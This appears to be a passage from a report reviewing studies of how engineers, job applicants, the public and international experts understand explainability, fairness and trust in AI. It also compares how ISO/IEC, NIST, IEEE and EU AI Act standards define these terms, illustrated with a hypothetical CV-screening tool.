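In five of the eight examples Bhatt and colleagues list, the explanations went to engineers. In the other three, they went to loan officers, insurance analysts or content moderators. None went to the borrowers or other people the decisions affected. Good explanations were hard to calculate quickly, some could leak private data, and many conflicted with what experts in the field believed.

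Many organisations treated the experts' judgement as the right answer and wanted explanations to match it. Comparing explanations with expert judgement tests their plausibility, but not their faithfulness to how the tool works. If an explanation attributes the CV tool's scores to career gaps and an experienced recruiter finds this absurd, the explanation may still be correct, because the fault may be in the tool.

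Most of the organisations that already used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they probably cared more about the subject than most companies did. The interviews cannot show how common any practice is across the industry.

Newer studies report similar findings. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) surveyed software developers, who wanted explanation tools for work such as debugging but found existing ones inadequate. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study of practitioners who work with language software, found no consensus on what explainability means. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) describes 22 interviews that the researcher Cools held at the BBC, mostly with technical staff. The BBC's policies and AI principles covered transparency and explainability,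 but its teams interpreted and applied them differently.

There is less evidence about "trust" and "fairness". Bhatt and colleagues define trustworthiness as the extent to which people can reasonably trust a model's outputs, but this definition is their own and did not come from the interviews. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier reviews that AI specialists favour popular measures that are easy to calculate, such as demographic parity. Nearly half of the studies that try to reduce unfairness rely on a single measure. This is evidence of what specialists find practical, which may differ from what they think is fair.

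### Which fairness measures lay people choose

*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) tested whether ordinary people's judgements of fairness follow any of the standard formulas. The study recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each worker compared up to 20 pairs of algorithms, and the two in each pair were always equally accurate. For each pair, the worker saw the race, sex and real outcome of ten imaginary people, along with what each algorithm had predicted for them, and picked the algorithm that was "more discriminatory".

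A program worked out which of four fairness measures best fitted each worker's choices. Demographic parity best fitted 80% of workers in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, and no other measure best fitted more than 4%.

A similar choice between two CV tools might look like this, with five men and five women applying:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Men invited | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
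| Women invited | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Qualified men invited | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Qualified women invited | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Correct decisions | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Someone who compares selection rates will call Tool B more discriminatory, because it invites every man but only three of the women. If they compare qualified applicants instead, they will call Tool A more discriminatory, because it rejects half of the qualified men and none of the qualified women. This comparison takes more work because they have to check who was qualified in each group. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) notes that even college-educated people cannot reliably work out such percentages in their heads, and that the way researchers display the data can therefore sway the answers.

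Demographic parity may have done well partly because it is the easiest measure to see. Srivastava and colleagues tried to rule this out by calculating the figures for a smaller group of participants. Parity still fitted 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario, which is not the majority they claim.

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) put a different question to 200 people in the US and got a different answer. They told participants that a loan officer had $50,000 to lend to two applicants with different repayment rates. Participants rated how fair it would be to give all the money to the applicant with the higher rate, to split it equally, and to split it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives the first applicant about $31,800 and the second about $18,200.

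People rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one whatever the repayment rates were. A second experiment, with 1,800 people, also stated the applicants' race, and people again rated the proportional split fairest. Race affected one comparison. With rates of 70% and 40%, people rated an equal split fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, but only when that applicant was white.

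Saxena and colleagues call the proportional split "calibrated fairness", but it has little to do with calibration in the sense of scores that match real outcomes. Their result does not contradict the support for demographic parity, because their participants divided money between two individuals and never compared groups. An employer could not copy the split that participants preferred, because an interview cannot be divided between candidates.

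### Newer experiments on fairness

Luo and colleagues explained eight fairness measures to people without AI expertise and let them choose, or invent their own, for a system that rates borrowers' credit. They analysed the choices of 26 people, who paired a measure with a fact about the borrower, such as gender or age, 128 times. Participants most often chose counterfactual fairness (31 pairings), followed by customised measures (28) and equal opportunity (20). Nobody chose demographic parity. Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different facts.

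The participants also worried about facts that discrimination law does not cover. Fifteen wanted to check whether having a registered telephone affected the result, and one called the use of telephone data "nonsense". Participants also tolerated less unfairness than specialists usually do. For age, those who chose counterfactual fairness accepted a deviation of 6% on average, while specialists often allow 10% or 20%.

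The difference from the earlier 80% for demographic parity may have several causes. Srivastava and colleagues inferred a measure from quick comparisons of groups, while Luo and colleagues explained the measures and asked which facts about a person should not matter, a question that leads naturally to counterfactual fairness. Luo and colleagues also used a weaker version of counterfactual fairness than Kusner and colleagues proposed, because it changes one fact and leaves everything else the same, even a career gap caused by a disability. Their study had only 26 participants, so it is good evidence of how lay people reason but not of how many hold each view.

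People's answers also change when they are told what causes a difference. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most of them with some technical knowledge, about a system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on the first race was 88% accurate and one trained only on the second was 78% accurate. Participants rated three final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for the first race and 78% for the second.

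Participants preferred equal accuracy when they knew of no difference between the groups, but when they saw a gap, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept it. This is surprising because the system with 88% accuracy for both races would help the second group without hurting the first, though the statistical evidence that people preferred the gap to that option was weak. They were less inclined to accept a gap when the group with better results had supplied more training data, which suggests they cared whether the gap came from the illness or from the data collection.

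*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,193 people in total. Participants read about an algorithm that either scored job applicants' CVs and cover letters or advised courts on bail. Some read that it treated everyone equally regardless of group, others that it favoured historically marginalised groups, and others that it favoured privileged ones.

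People of all political views approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they split over favouring marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated this as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as favouring the privileged. In the bail experiment, opinions divided by race instead of politics. Telling participants that past decisions had been unjust didn't change their views. People also disagreed about which groups, if any, were marginalised. That disagreement is partly factual, but there is also an underlying conflict of values about whether an employer should make up for past injustice.

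A simple average can hide such divisions. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) grouped participants by which measures they cared about in a job-matching system. The two largest clusters, with 89% of participants, cared only about how well the system performed. The smaller clusters were generally concerned with fairness.

Lima and colleagues also mention two earlier studies, one about bail and the other about predicting child maltreatment, in which lay people preferred equal error rates. Together, the experiments give no single lay definition of fairness, but they show that most people reject open favouritism towards the privileged, and that their choice of measure changes with the stakes, the options and what they know about the cause of a gap.

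### What people want when an AI system judges them

Choosing a fairness formula is an unusual task for a job applicant. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, instead asked 1,919 US job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather have evaluate them. Each person made eight such choices. The researchers varied six features at random, so they could estimate how much each one raised the chance that people chose a system:

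| Change to the hiring system | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A person decides after suggestions from the AI, instead of the AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A person decides among the applicants whom the AI lets through, instead of the AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A person reviews a rejection again (appeal) | 15.6 |
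| Applicants can ask for human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a "meaningful explanation" | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued having a person decide about as much as a large cut in errors. They valued an explanation less than half as much, and an audit even less. An audit may protect a group, but a rejected applicant cannot use it.

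Participants valued the chance to appeal about as much when a system wrongly rejected 10 of every 100 qualified people as when it wrongly rejected 30. If they valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should have wanted it more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues think people may partly value a chance to challenge a decision for its own sake, as a sign of respect. They also accept that participants who saw the high error rate may have doubted that an appeal would work.

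The choices were hypothetical and every feature was free, whereas real appeals take time and may fail. The experiment also did not specify what a "meaningful explanation" contained, so it cannot show whether applicants want a list of inputs, advice on what to change or a justification. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Lyons and others that found rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. An applicant who does not know why they were rejected will have little to say on appeal, so an employer should not treat appeals and explanations as substitutes.

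Participants also rated their willingness to apply to employers that use AI (3.24 out of 5 on average) higher than the legitimacy of AI hiring (2.85). About 8% doubted its legitimacy but still intended to apply.

### Fairness as access and inclusion

Most of these experiments took place in the US or Britain, or recruited people there. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Mexico, Jamaica and France. They asked each one to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context".

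The experts described fairness more as access to AI and a say in its design than as equal results. One said that people cannot call a system fair if they "cannot even access it". A measure based on applicants would miss this problem. Suppose 1,000 qualified people live in a city and 1,000 in a rural district, but only 200 of the rural ones have the internet connection to apply. If everyone who can apply does, and the CV tool invites 10% of applicants from each place, it satisfies demographic parity, but 100 people from the city get interviews and only 20 from the district.

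The experts also wanted explanations in local languages and familiar terms. One described farmers who asked how an AI tool had predicted rain. Nobody could tell them, and they became uneasy about sharing their data. These experts took transparency to mean that people could question a decision and trace how it was made. The US job seekers wanted something similar from an appeal.

The interviews show that such meanings exist, but not how common they are in any country. The participants were specialists, mostly in AI, and most countries had only one participant. The wording of the question also encouraged them to look for cultural differences. There is reason to be careful with individual quotations too, since the paper credits a remark about Māori families to someone it lists under Bangladesh.

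### What surveys of trust measure

The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne ran it, and the consulting firm KPMG partly funded it. It found that 54% of people were wary of trusting AI and 72% accepted its use, so at least 26% must have been both wary and accepting. People also had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety or its effects on society, so how trustworthy they found it depended on which of these they were judging.

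"Wary" can include people who are undecided. Gillespie and colleagues describe three in five people in richer countries as "unwilling or unsure" about trusting AI. But Melbourne Business School's announcement of the results, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), reported that more than half of people globally were "unwilling", although being unsure about trusting AI is different from refusing to trust it.

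Other surveys use the same word for attitudes towards governments and companies:

- **Regulators.** Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and reports whether people trust their own country, the EU, the US and China to regulate AI. More people trusted their own country and the EU than trusted the US or China.
- **Companies.** Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) draws on surveys in more than 40 countries that ask whether people trust an AI brand to "do the right thing".
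- **Government agencies.** The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, asked how confident people were that agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. The survey covered 33 of its members, according to OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026).

A rejected job applicant could trust the EU to regulate hiring tools, distrust the vendor, and be willing to use a chatbot to write the next application. These attitudes would be consistent with one another, but a headline about "trust in AI" could be based on any of them.

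The OECD's question is the most specific, because it names the benefits and protections people might be confident of. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that more people were confident of better-tailored services (43%) and lower costs (42%) than of fair and unbiased treatment (35%), openness about where agencies use AI (34%) or protection for personal data (32%). Not all the others lacked confidence, since up to a quarter of people gave a neutral answer or did not know.

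Even so, someone with little confidence that they would be treated fairly might doubt the software or the officials who use it. People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, so the answers partly measure trust in government. Each person also had to interpret "fair" for themselves. Two people who both expect an agency to make errors at the same rate for every group could answer differently if only one of them considers equal error rates fair.

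### Dominant meanings by audience

Some of the cells below record a gap, because no study described here measured what that audience means by the word.

| Audience | Explainable | Fair | Trust or trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Shows which inputs drove an output, mainly for finding faults: Bhatt and colleagues | Meets a simple group measure, often demographic parity: earlier reviews cited by Luo and colleagues | Not measured |
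| People subject to decisions | Valued, but less than a human decision; preferred content not tested: Wang and colleagues | No single meaning; most often, changing an irrelevant fact leaves the result the same: Luo and colleagues | Not measured directly; willingness to apply exceeds belief in legitimacy: Wang and colleagues |
| General public | Not measured directly; the nearest question concerns openness about where governments use AI: OECD | Equal treatment regardless of group, with a split over favouring marginalised groups: Lima and colleagues | Willingness to trust AI systems, separate from accepting their use: Gillespie and colleagues |
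| Experts in 10 countries | Makes sense in local languages and familiar terms: Oguine and colleagues | Gives people access and a say in design: Oguine and colleagues | Grows when people can question and trace decisions: Oguine and colleagues |

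## What published standards say about the three words

A standards committee has to publish one text for engineers, applicants and voters, who may each mean something different by "fair". ISO, IEC, IEEE and NIST mainly handle such disagreement by defining a word loosely enough for all sides to accept, declining to define it, or letting the organisation using the standard choose the meaning or the limit and record its reasons.

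In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" only a possibility. A vendor that claims to follow a document must do what comes after "shall" and may ignore the rest.

### Trustworthiness as meeting expectations

SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), supplies terms for other AI standards. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". Jeon's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working page for a group within SC 42, lists the vocabulary's definitions alongside those in other ISO and IEC documents.

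Under this definition, a vendor that calls its CV tool trustworthy needs evidence that somebody can check, so satisfied customers are not enough. Under a note to the definition, organisations can be trustworthy as well as products, which partly answers the objection that only people can deserve trust.

The definition doesn't specify whose expectations count. SC 42 defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision, is affected by it or believes they are. That includes both the employer, who expects the tool to consider career gaps, and the applicant who was ill, who expects it to ignore them. No tool can meet both expectations. Few hiring tools could qualify as trustworthy if they had to satisfy every stakeholder, but requiring them to satisfy only some means that somebody has to choose which ones.

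"Expectation" is also ambiguous, since it can mean what people think will happen or what they think they are owed. An applicant rejected by 100 automated systems may expect the next one to be no better, so a poor tool would meet that expectation.

The vocabulary gives twelve examples of characteristics that make something trustworthy, including reliability, security, privacy and accountability. Fairness and explainability are not among them, although the standard discusses both under its trustworthiness heading. A vendor could verify all twelve without comparing how the tool treats men and women.

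### Rival definitions of bias

The matrix contains three different definitions of "bias", which give different answers about the CV tool's penalty for career gaps:

| ISO/IEC document | Definition of bias | Is the penalty biased? |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of trustworthiness (2020) | Favouritism towards some things, people or groups over others | Yes, if it counts as favouring people without gaps |
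| Guidelines on testing AI (2020) | The distance between a model's prediction and a "desired fair prediction" | It depends on which score would be fair |
| Report on bias (2021) and vocabulary (2022) | A systematic difference in how something or someone is treated | Yes, whether or not the penalty is justified |

Testers using the testing definition have to decide what is fair before they can measure bias, although the definition looks the most precise because it produces a number. The rejected applicant scored 0.45 and would have scored 0.73 without the career gap. The bias is 0.28 if a fair prediction ignores illness, and zero if it counts the gap. Two testers can therefore agree on the formula and every score and still report different results.

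Some of this inconsistency is historical. The matrix marks older entries on bias as early working definitions that are now deprecated. SC 42 has since moved to the neutral definition, but the older documents were still in publication when the matrix was compiled.

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) notes that, under the neutral definition, tools that sort things into classes cannot work without bias. A tool that treated everything alike would give everything the same label. A vendor therefore cannot sensibly advertise a "bias-free" CV tool in this sense, and the question becomes which biases are unwanted.

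The 2021 report is less clear on that question. Its introduction treats bias as desired when a system needs it to meet its objectives, and as unwanted when it is not an intended part of those objectives. By that test, the career-gap penalty would be acceptable whenever the employer meant to include it. But the report also gives a CV-screening algorithm that favours continuous service as an example of unwanted bias, because it disadvantages carers returning to work. An employer could have chosen that preference on purpose, so identifying unwanted bias also requires somebody to judge the objectives themselves.

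### Who answers "how" and who answers "why"

"Explainability" also has several definitions. SC 42 acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field in the introduction to its specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (ISO/IEC, 2025). NIST gives its definitions in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk framework.

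| Document | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC testing guidelines (2020) | How well people understand how a system reached a result | How well people understand how the underlying technology works |
| ISO/IEC vocabulary (2022) | A system's ability to express the important factors behind its results, in answer to "Why?" | No entry in the matrix |
| NIST framework (2023) | How a system made a decision | Why it made the decision, and what the output means to the user |
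| ISO/IEC specification (2025) | What enables a particular audience to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour | Covered by "explainability" as an umbrella term |

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, explainability covers why a system made a decision, while NIST uses "interpretability" for that. Suppose an employer's contract promises an "explainable" tool. The vendor could follow NIST and describe how the model adds up its inputs, while the employer, following ISO/IEC, expected the main factors behind each applicant's rejection. They disagree only about what the word means, and could have avoided the dispute by stating in the contract which document's definition applied.

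The 2025 specification handles "black box" better, with two separate entries in its ISO/IEC draft of March 2025. A "closed box" is a system from which people can obtain only the outputs, and an "opaque box" is one whose structure people cannot follow. If a vendor sells the three-input CV model as an online service and keeps the weights secret, the model is closed but not opaque. A large neural network with published weights is opaque but not closed. Publishing the weights would let people see how the CV model works but would do little to explain the neural network, so with the two senses separated, people can tell which remedy to ask for.

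### Two definitions from one workshop

While SC 42 was still drafting this specification, the AI Standards Hub, a UK programme, invited people from companies, government, civil society and universities to comment on it at a workshop on 11 January 2023. Two experts involved in the drafting, Adam Leon Smith and Lauriane Aufrant, guided the workshop. The Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* reports that participants spent most of their time on definitions.

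They ended with two for "explainability":

- **Marked "policy":** the ability to give stakeholders concise, accessible, sufficient and useful information beyond the system's results. This can include documents about how people developed the system, a statement of its limitations, or basic training in algorithms.
- **Marked "algorithms":** the capability of a system to correctly produce the reasons for its own behaviour, in time for people to check whether it is working as it should.

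An employer could meet the first definition with a leaflet about its CV tool, even if no applicant ever learned why they were rejected. The second definition requires the reasons given to be correct. Like David Chalmers's numbered words, the labels separate the meanings and leave people to argue about which kind of explainability they need.

In the online discussion afterwards, one participant found the labels too narrow and did not remember the workshop discussing them much. The participant also asked why "transparency" had no policy definition. Smith agreed that "AI system" would be a better label than "algorithms" and offered to raise "policy" with the committee. Another participant wanted a clear distinction between models that experts can follow and secondary methods that analyse a black box, roughly the difference between interpretable models and post hoc explanations.

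SC 42's September 2025 specification has a single definition and uses neither label. It counts a system as explainable if the system "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". This improves on the older definitions by mentioning an audience. A vendor that calls its tool explainable must now be ready to say to whom, since a tool can be explainable to engineers but not to applicants.

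But "reasons" covers more than it seems to. According to the ISO/IEC draft, a reason can be either of two things:

- A **rationale** identifies what affected the system's decision.
- A **justification** is information that would be sufficient to choose the decision, with no assumption that it affected the system.

Suppose the employer truthfully tells the applicant that 100 other candidates had more management experience. That would be enough to justify giving them the 100 interviews. But the CV tool has no input for management experience, so that experience played no part in the rejection. Under the draft's definitions, the employer's statement is a justification, and it is also an explanation once somebody expresses it clearly, even though it isn't faithful. The workshop's word "correctly" would have ruled it out as an account of the system's reasons.

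One argument for the wider definition is that people sometimes want to know whether a decision was defensible. A doctor, for example, may reasonably check a diagnosis against the medical evidence without asking how the software reached it. The draft also has an annex on the dangers of persuasive explanations. But a vendor that claims to meet the definition should say which kind of reason it provides, because a rejected applicant will normally assume that the reason given is the real one.

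### Explanation needs by stakeholder

The specification sorts people's purposes by role. Developers want to find and fix faults, users want to decide how far to rely on a system, providers want to show that they comply with the law, and policymakers want to know what the methods can do. It also has headings for auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", the people whom a system affects. These roles need different explanations, so one explanation should not be expected to suit everyone.

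The published ISO/IEC specification doesn't settle whose needs come first when they conflict, for example over whether the vendor should publish the penalty for a gap. It also emphasizes methods. Technical approaches take up about 25 pages, while the objectives of AI subjects share a single page with those of several other groups.

### Declining to define fairness

SC 42 declined to define fairness in its 2021 report on bias "because of its highly socially and ethically contextual nature". The committee says that what people consider fair varies with culture, generation, place and political opinion. It uses "bias" mainly for the inputs and parts of a system, and "fairness" for the system's effects on people.

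Two examples show how bias differs from unfairness. A university that hires far more people with relevant qualifications than people without them is biased, but can be fair. A policy of rejecting every candidate is unbiased because it treats everyone alike, but qualified candidates would call it unfair.

An earlier passage does describe fairness, as treatment that respects established facts, beliefs and norms and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. People who disagree about fairness will disagree about which discrimination is "unjust". They may also dispute the norms. For example, the recruiters whose decisions trained the CV tool had an established norm of marking people down for career gaps.

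One of the report's examples also reflects a disputed view of fairness. The report lists as a positive effect a hiring system that favours one gender to make up for past underrepresentation, and says developers can do this "to ensure a fair result". Lima and colleagues found that people are divided over such preferences, and EU law restricts automatic ones.

The report declines to define fairness but gives formulas for measuring it. It covers equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality, which means equal false positive rates. It also names two other measures in one sentence. Neither predictive parity, which COMPAS's vendor relied on, nor calibration has its own entry. An organisation choosing a measure from the report would therefore find ProPublica's side of the COMPAS dispute better represented. The chapter also does not warn that equalised odds and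 predictive parity cannot both hold for an imperfect tool when base rates differ.

ISO/IEC leaves the choice of measure to the organisation, along with the largest acceptable difference between groups, called "delta". A system can then count as "sufficiently fair" if the groups' results differ by less than a sufficiently small delta. The CV tool that selected 60% of one group and 30% of another shows how much depends on these choices:

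| Measure | Largest gap between groups | Delta of 5 points | Delta of 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity | 0 points | Pass | Pass |
| Predictive equality | 21 points | Fail | Pass |
| Equalised odds | 21 points | Fail | Pass |
| Demographic parity | 30 points | Fail | Fail |

A difference of 25 points is large in hiring, but the report sets no limit that would rule it out. As a technical report, it contains no requirements and says only that organisations "can" justify their measure and fix the delta before testing. It is valuable because it explains how to state a fairness claim so that others can check it, but each organisation still decides what to claim.

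### Limits that organisations set for themselves

SC 42 turned some of this advice into requirements in ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). In the final draft, on which members voted between June and September 2024, an organisation "shall":

- decide before evaluating a system how much error it will tolerate
- justify that choice in writing
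- make its acceptance criteria testable, and give numbers for those about outputs
- tell relevant stakeholders if the system is correct more often for some groups than for others, and explain the difference.

Recording the limit in advance makes it harder to change to fit the results. An employer might decide that its CV tool may wrongly reject at most 20% of qualified applicants, then find that it wrongly rejects 24%. Without a record, the employer could decide afterwards that the limit had been 25%.

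The tolerances concern what the draft calls functional correctness, meaning how often and how precisely a system gives the right result. They don't limit the gap between groups. Suppose an employer sets the maximum at 25%, and the tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 24% of qualified women. Both rates are within the limit. The employer must disclose the difference and explain it, perhaps by saying the training data included few women, but this clause doesn't require the employer to close the gap.

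Another clause does require organisations to assess and treat any risks of unwanted bias they identify. Again, they must first decide which bias is unwanted, using sources such as the law, customers' expectations and their own policies. What counts as "correct" also depends on the labels, which may repeat recruiters' mistakes. The draft partly deals with this by asking organisations, where appropriate, to consider the effects of using labels as stand-ins for things that nobody can observe directly.

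The organisation must also declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. The clause specifies no consequence if they are dissatisfied. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which opposed Smart Check, could have recorded its objection under such a rule, and the pilot could still have gone ahead.

The draft is stricter about disclosure. A vendor must reveal aspects of its AI system that can affect unwanted bias, subject to legal limits, and must justify anything it withholds. An employer could use this to learn how the vendor chose its training data. The requirement is one of the clearest improvements on the 2021 report, because a buyer can check whether the vendor has complied without first agreeing on what is fair.

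### NIST's framework and its principles for explanations

NIST's voluntary framework lists seven groups of characteristics for trustworthy AI, which, unlike the twelve ISO/IEC examples, include explainability and fairness. Under the framework, a system must be valid and reliable to be trustworthy, and its trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, so a vendor could not make up for an unfair tool with excellent security. But the framework leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement.

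NIST is also unusually frank about trade-offs. It notes that analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but that how to resolve it depends on the values at stake. It asks organisations to resolve such conflicts openly and in a way they can justify. An employer could therefore follow the framework whether it gave up some accuracy for a simpler model or some simplicity for a more accurate one, as long as it defended its choice. NIST's *Measure*, part of the guidance that accompanies the framework, also lets organisations leave a characteristic unmeasured if they document this.

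NIST says standards of fairness are hard to define, for much the same reasons SC 42 gives. It adds that reducing harmful bias is not enough to make a system fair. Predictions can be balanced across groups even when disabled people, or people without a good internet connection, cannot use the system at all. Oguine and colleagues interviewed experts from ten countries, who made the same point about access.

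For bias, the framework uses three categories from an earlier NIST publication, SP 1270. In the CV case they might look like this:

- **Systemic:** employers have long marked people down for career gaps, and the training data contain the results.
- **Computational and statistical:** the data include too few disabled applicants for accurate predictions.
- **Human-cognitive:** a recruiter sees a low score and reads the CV less generously.

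None of these requires prejudice or intent to discriminate, so NIST's "bias" is wider than the favouritism in the 2020 ISO/IEC overview. SC 42's 2021 report divides the sources differently, into human cognition, data and engineering decisions, and discusses bias in society mainly under human cognition. The difference matters if it affects the remedy. A company that sees the penalty for gaps as a mental habit may train its recruiters, while one that sees it as systemic may change the hiring rules.

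NIST (2021) takes a firmer position on the faithfulness of explanations than the 2025 ISO/IEC draft does. Its report, IR 8312, proposes four principles. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Users should be able to understand these explanations, which should correctly reflect the process that produced the output. The system should also work only in the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when its confidence is high enough.

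The remark about management experience would fail the third principle because it does not reflect how the tool reached its score. Under the fourth principle, a CV tool trained only on accountants' applications would have to pass a designer's application to a recruiter. Somebody still has to decide how confident the tool must be in its score, and how much detail to leave out so that an applicant can understand an accurate explanation. In the draft of the report, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) accepted that no single explanation suits everyone and described five categories of explanation for different users.

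### Levels and profiles from IEEE

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closer to a scale than any of the ISO documents. It grades transparency from level 0 upwards, separately for groups such as users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, a low level might require only written information about how the system behaves. Higher levels require the system to explain on request what it has just done and, at a further level, what it would do in a different situation.

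Such a scale lets a buyer write "level 3 for users" into a contract and test whether the vendor delivered it. It also gives each audience a separate level, so a high level for investigators cannot hide a low one for the public. The buyer, a regulator or a more specific standard must still set the level that a hiring tool needs.

IEEE 7003-2024 is a process standard, like most of the 2024 ISO/IEC draft. An organisation builds a "bias profile", which documents throughout a system's life whom the system may affect, which biases the organisation considered, and how it assessed and dealt with them. For the CV tool, the profile would show whether anyone had thought about illness before including career gaps. The applicant's lawyer could examine the profile, but even a complete one can describe a tool that many people consider unfair.

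### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Several of these texts are changing. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the 2023 framework "is being revised", and NIST will update the accompanying guidance afterwards. The passages on fairness are among those most likely to change, because NIST must follow the AI Action Plan's instructions on wording, as recorded on the page for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a critical infrastructure version.

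The ISO/IEC vocabulary predates the spread of chatbots, and national standards bodies list two amendments to it. The first, in SIST's *Koncepti in terminologija umetne inteligence* (2025), covers generative AI, and its public consultation in Slovenia ended in November 2025. Work on the second began in October 2025, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*. ISO and IEC issued a corrected version of the vocabulary in December 2025, which Slovenia adopted in July 2026 as SIST's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2026). An employer that wants a vendor to meet one of these definitions should name the edition as well as the document.

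## The European standards for the AI Act

A vendor can gain a legal advantage under the EU AI Act by following the standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the Act, once the European Commission has cited them in the Official Journal. Following an ISO or IEEE document gives no such advantage. The wording of the CEN and CENELEC drafts therefore matters more to the vendor of a CV tool than the wording of the ISO documents.

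### What the Act requires

The Act treats tools that filter job applications as high-risk, so their providers must meet detailed requirements. Four articles deal most directly with bias, explanation and trust. The last column of the table gives the matching drafts from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list that Luxembourg's standards body issued in July. "EN" marks a European standard and "prEN" a draft of one.

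| Article | What the vendor must do | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Examine the data for biases that are likely to affect safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps against them | prEN 18283 on bias, prEN 18284 on datasets |
| 13, transparency | Make the tool clear enough for the employer to interpret its scores and use them properly, and supply instructions | prEN 18229-2 |
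| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand the tool's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and overrule it | prEN 18229-3 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each, and state the tool's accuracy in the instructions | prEN 18282 on cybersecurity |

None of these articles defines fairness or explainability or sets a numerical threshold. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) points out that the standards bodies will have to define what "appropriate" handling of data means in practice.

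### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced that request in June 2025. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements).

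The list does not include fairness, explainability or trustworthiness, and it covers bias under datasets. The 2023 request, which Davis and Schmidt quote, asked for procedures to detect and address biases and the "potential for proxy discrimination". Such discrimination could arise when career gaps stand in for disability.

The item on transparency covers information for users of AI systems, and in hiring the user is the employer. The request also leaves out the right to an explanation in Article 86. The standards could therefore settle what the vendor must tell the employer and still leave open what the employer must tell a rejected applicant.

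The request does not make clear whether the standards must set pass marks. Its preamble describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", but its annex also allows specifications based on processes or methods, with objectively verifiable criteria "where applicable". JTC 21, the committee writing the standards, could therefore meet much of the request with process standards.

### Why JTC 21 is not simply adopting ISO standards

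The Commission's request allows JTC 21 to copy existing ISO standards only if they are compatible with the Act's definitions and aims and with EU values. Copying would have been quicker, but JTC 21 is writing its own standards on risk management and trustworthiness. It is developing a logging standard in parallel with SC 42, the international committee.

The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, a popular standard for managing AI within an organisation, could cover the Act's requirement for a quality management system. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, it said it had found the standard unsuitable, partly because of "foundational differences" over what risk means. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation normally relates to its own objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

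Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects some disabled applicants and none of them ever complains. A vendor worried about lawsuits and lost customers could rate this as a small risk to its objectives. Under the Act's definition, the harm to the applicants counts toward the risk even if it never costs the vendor anything.

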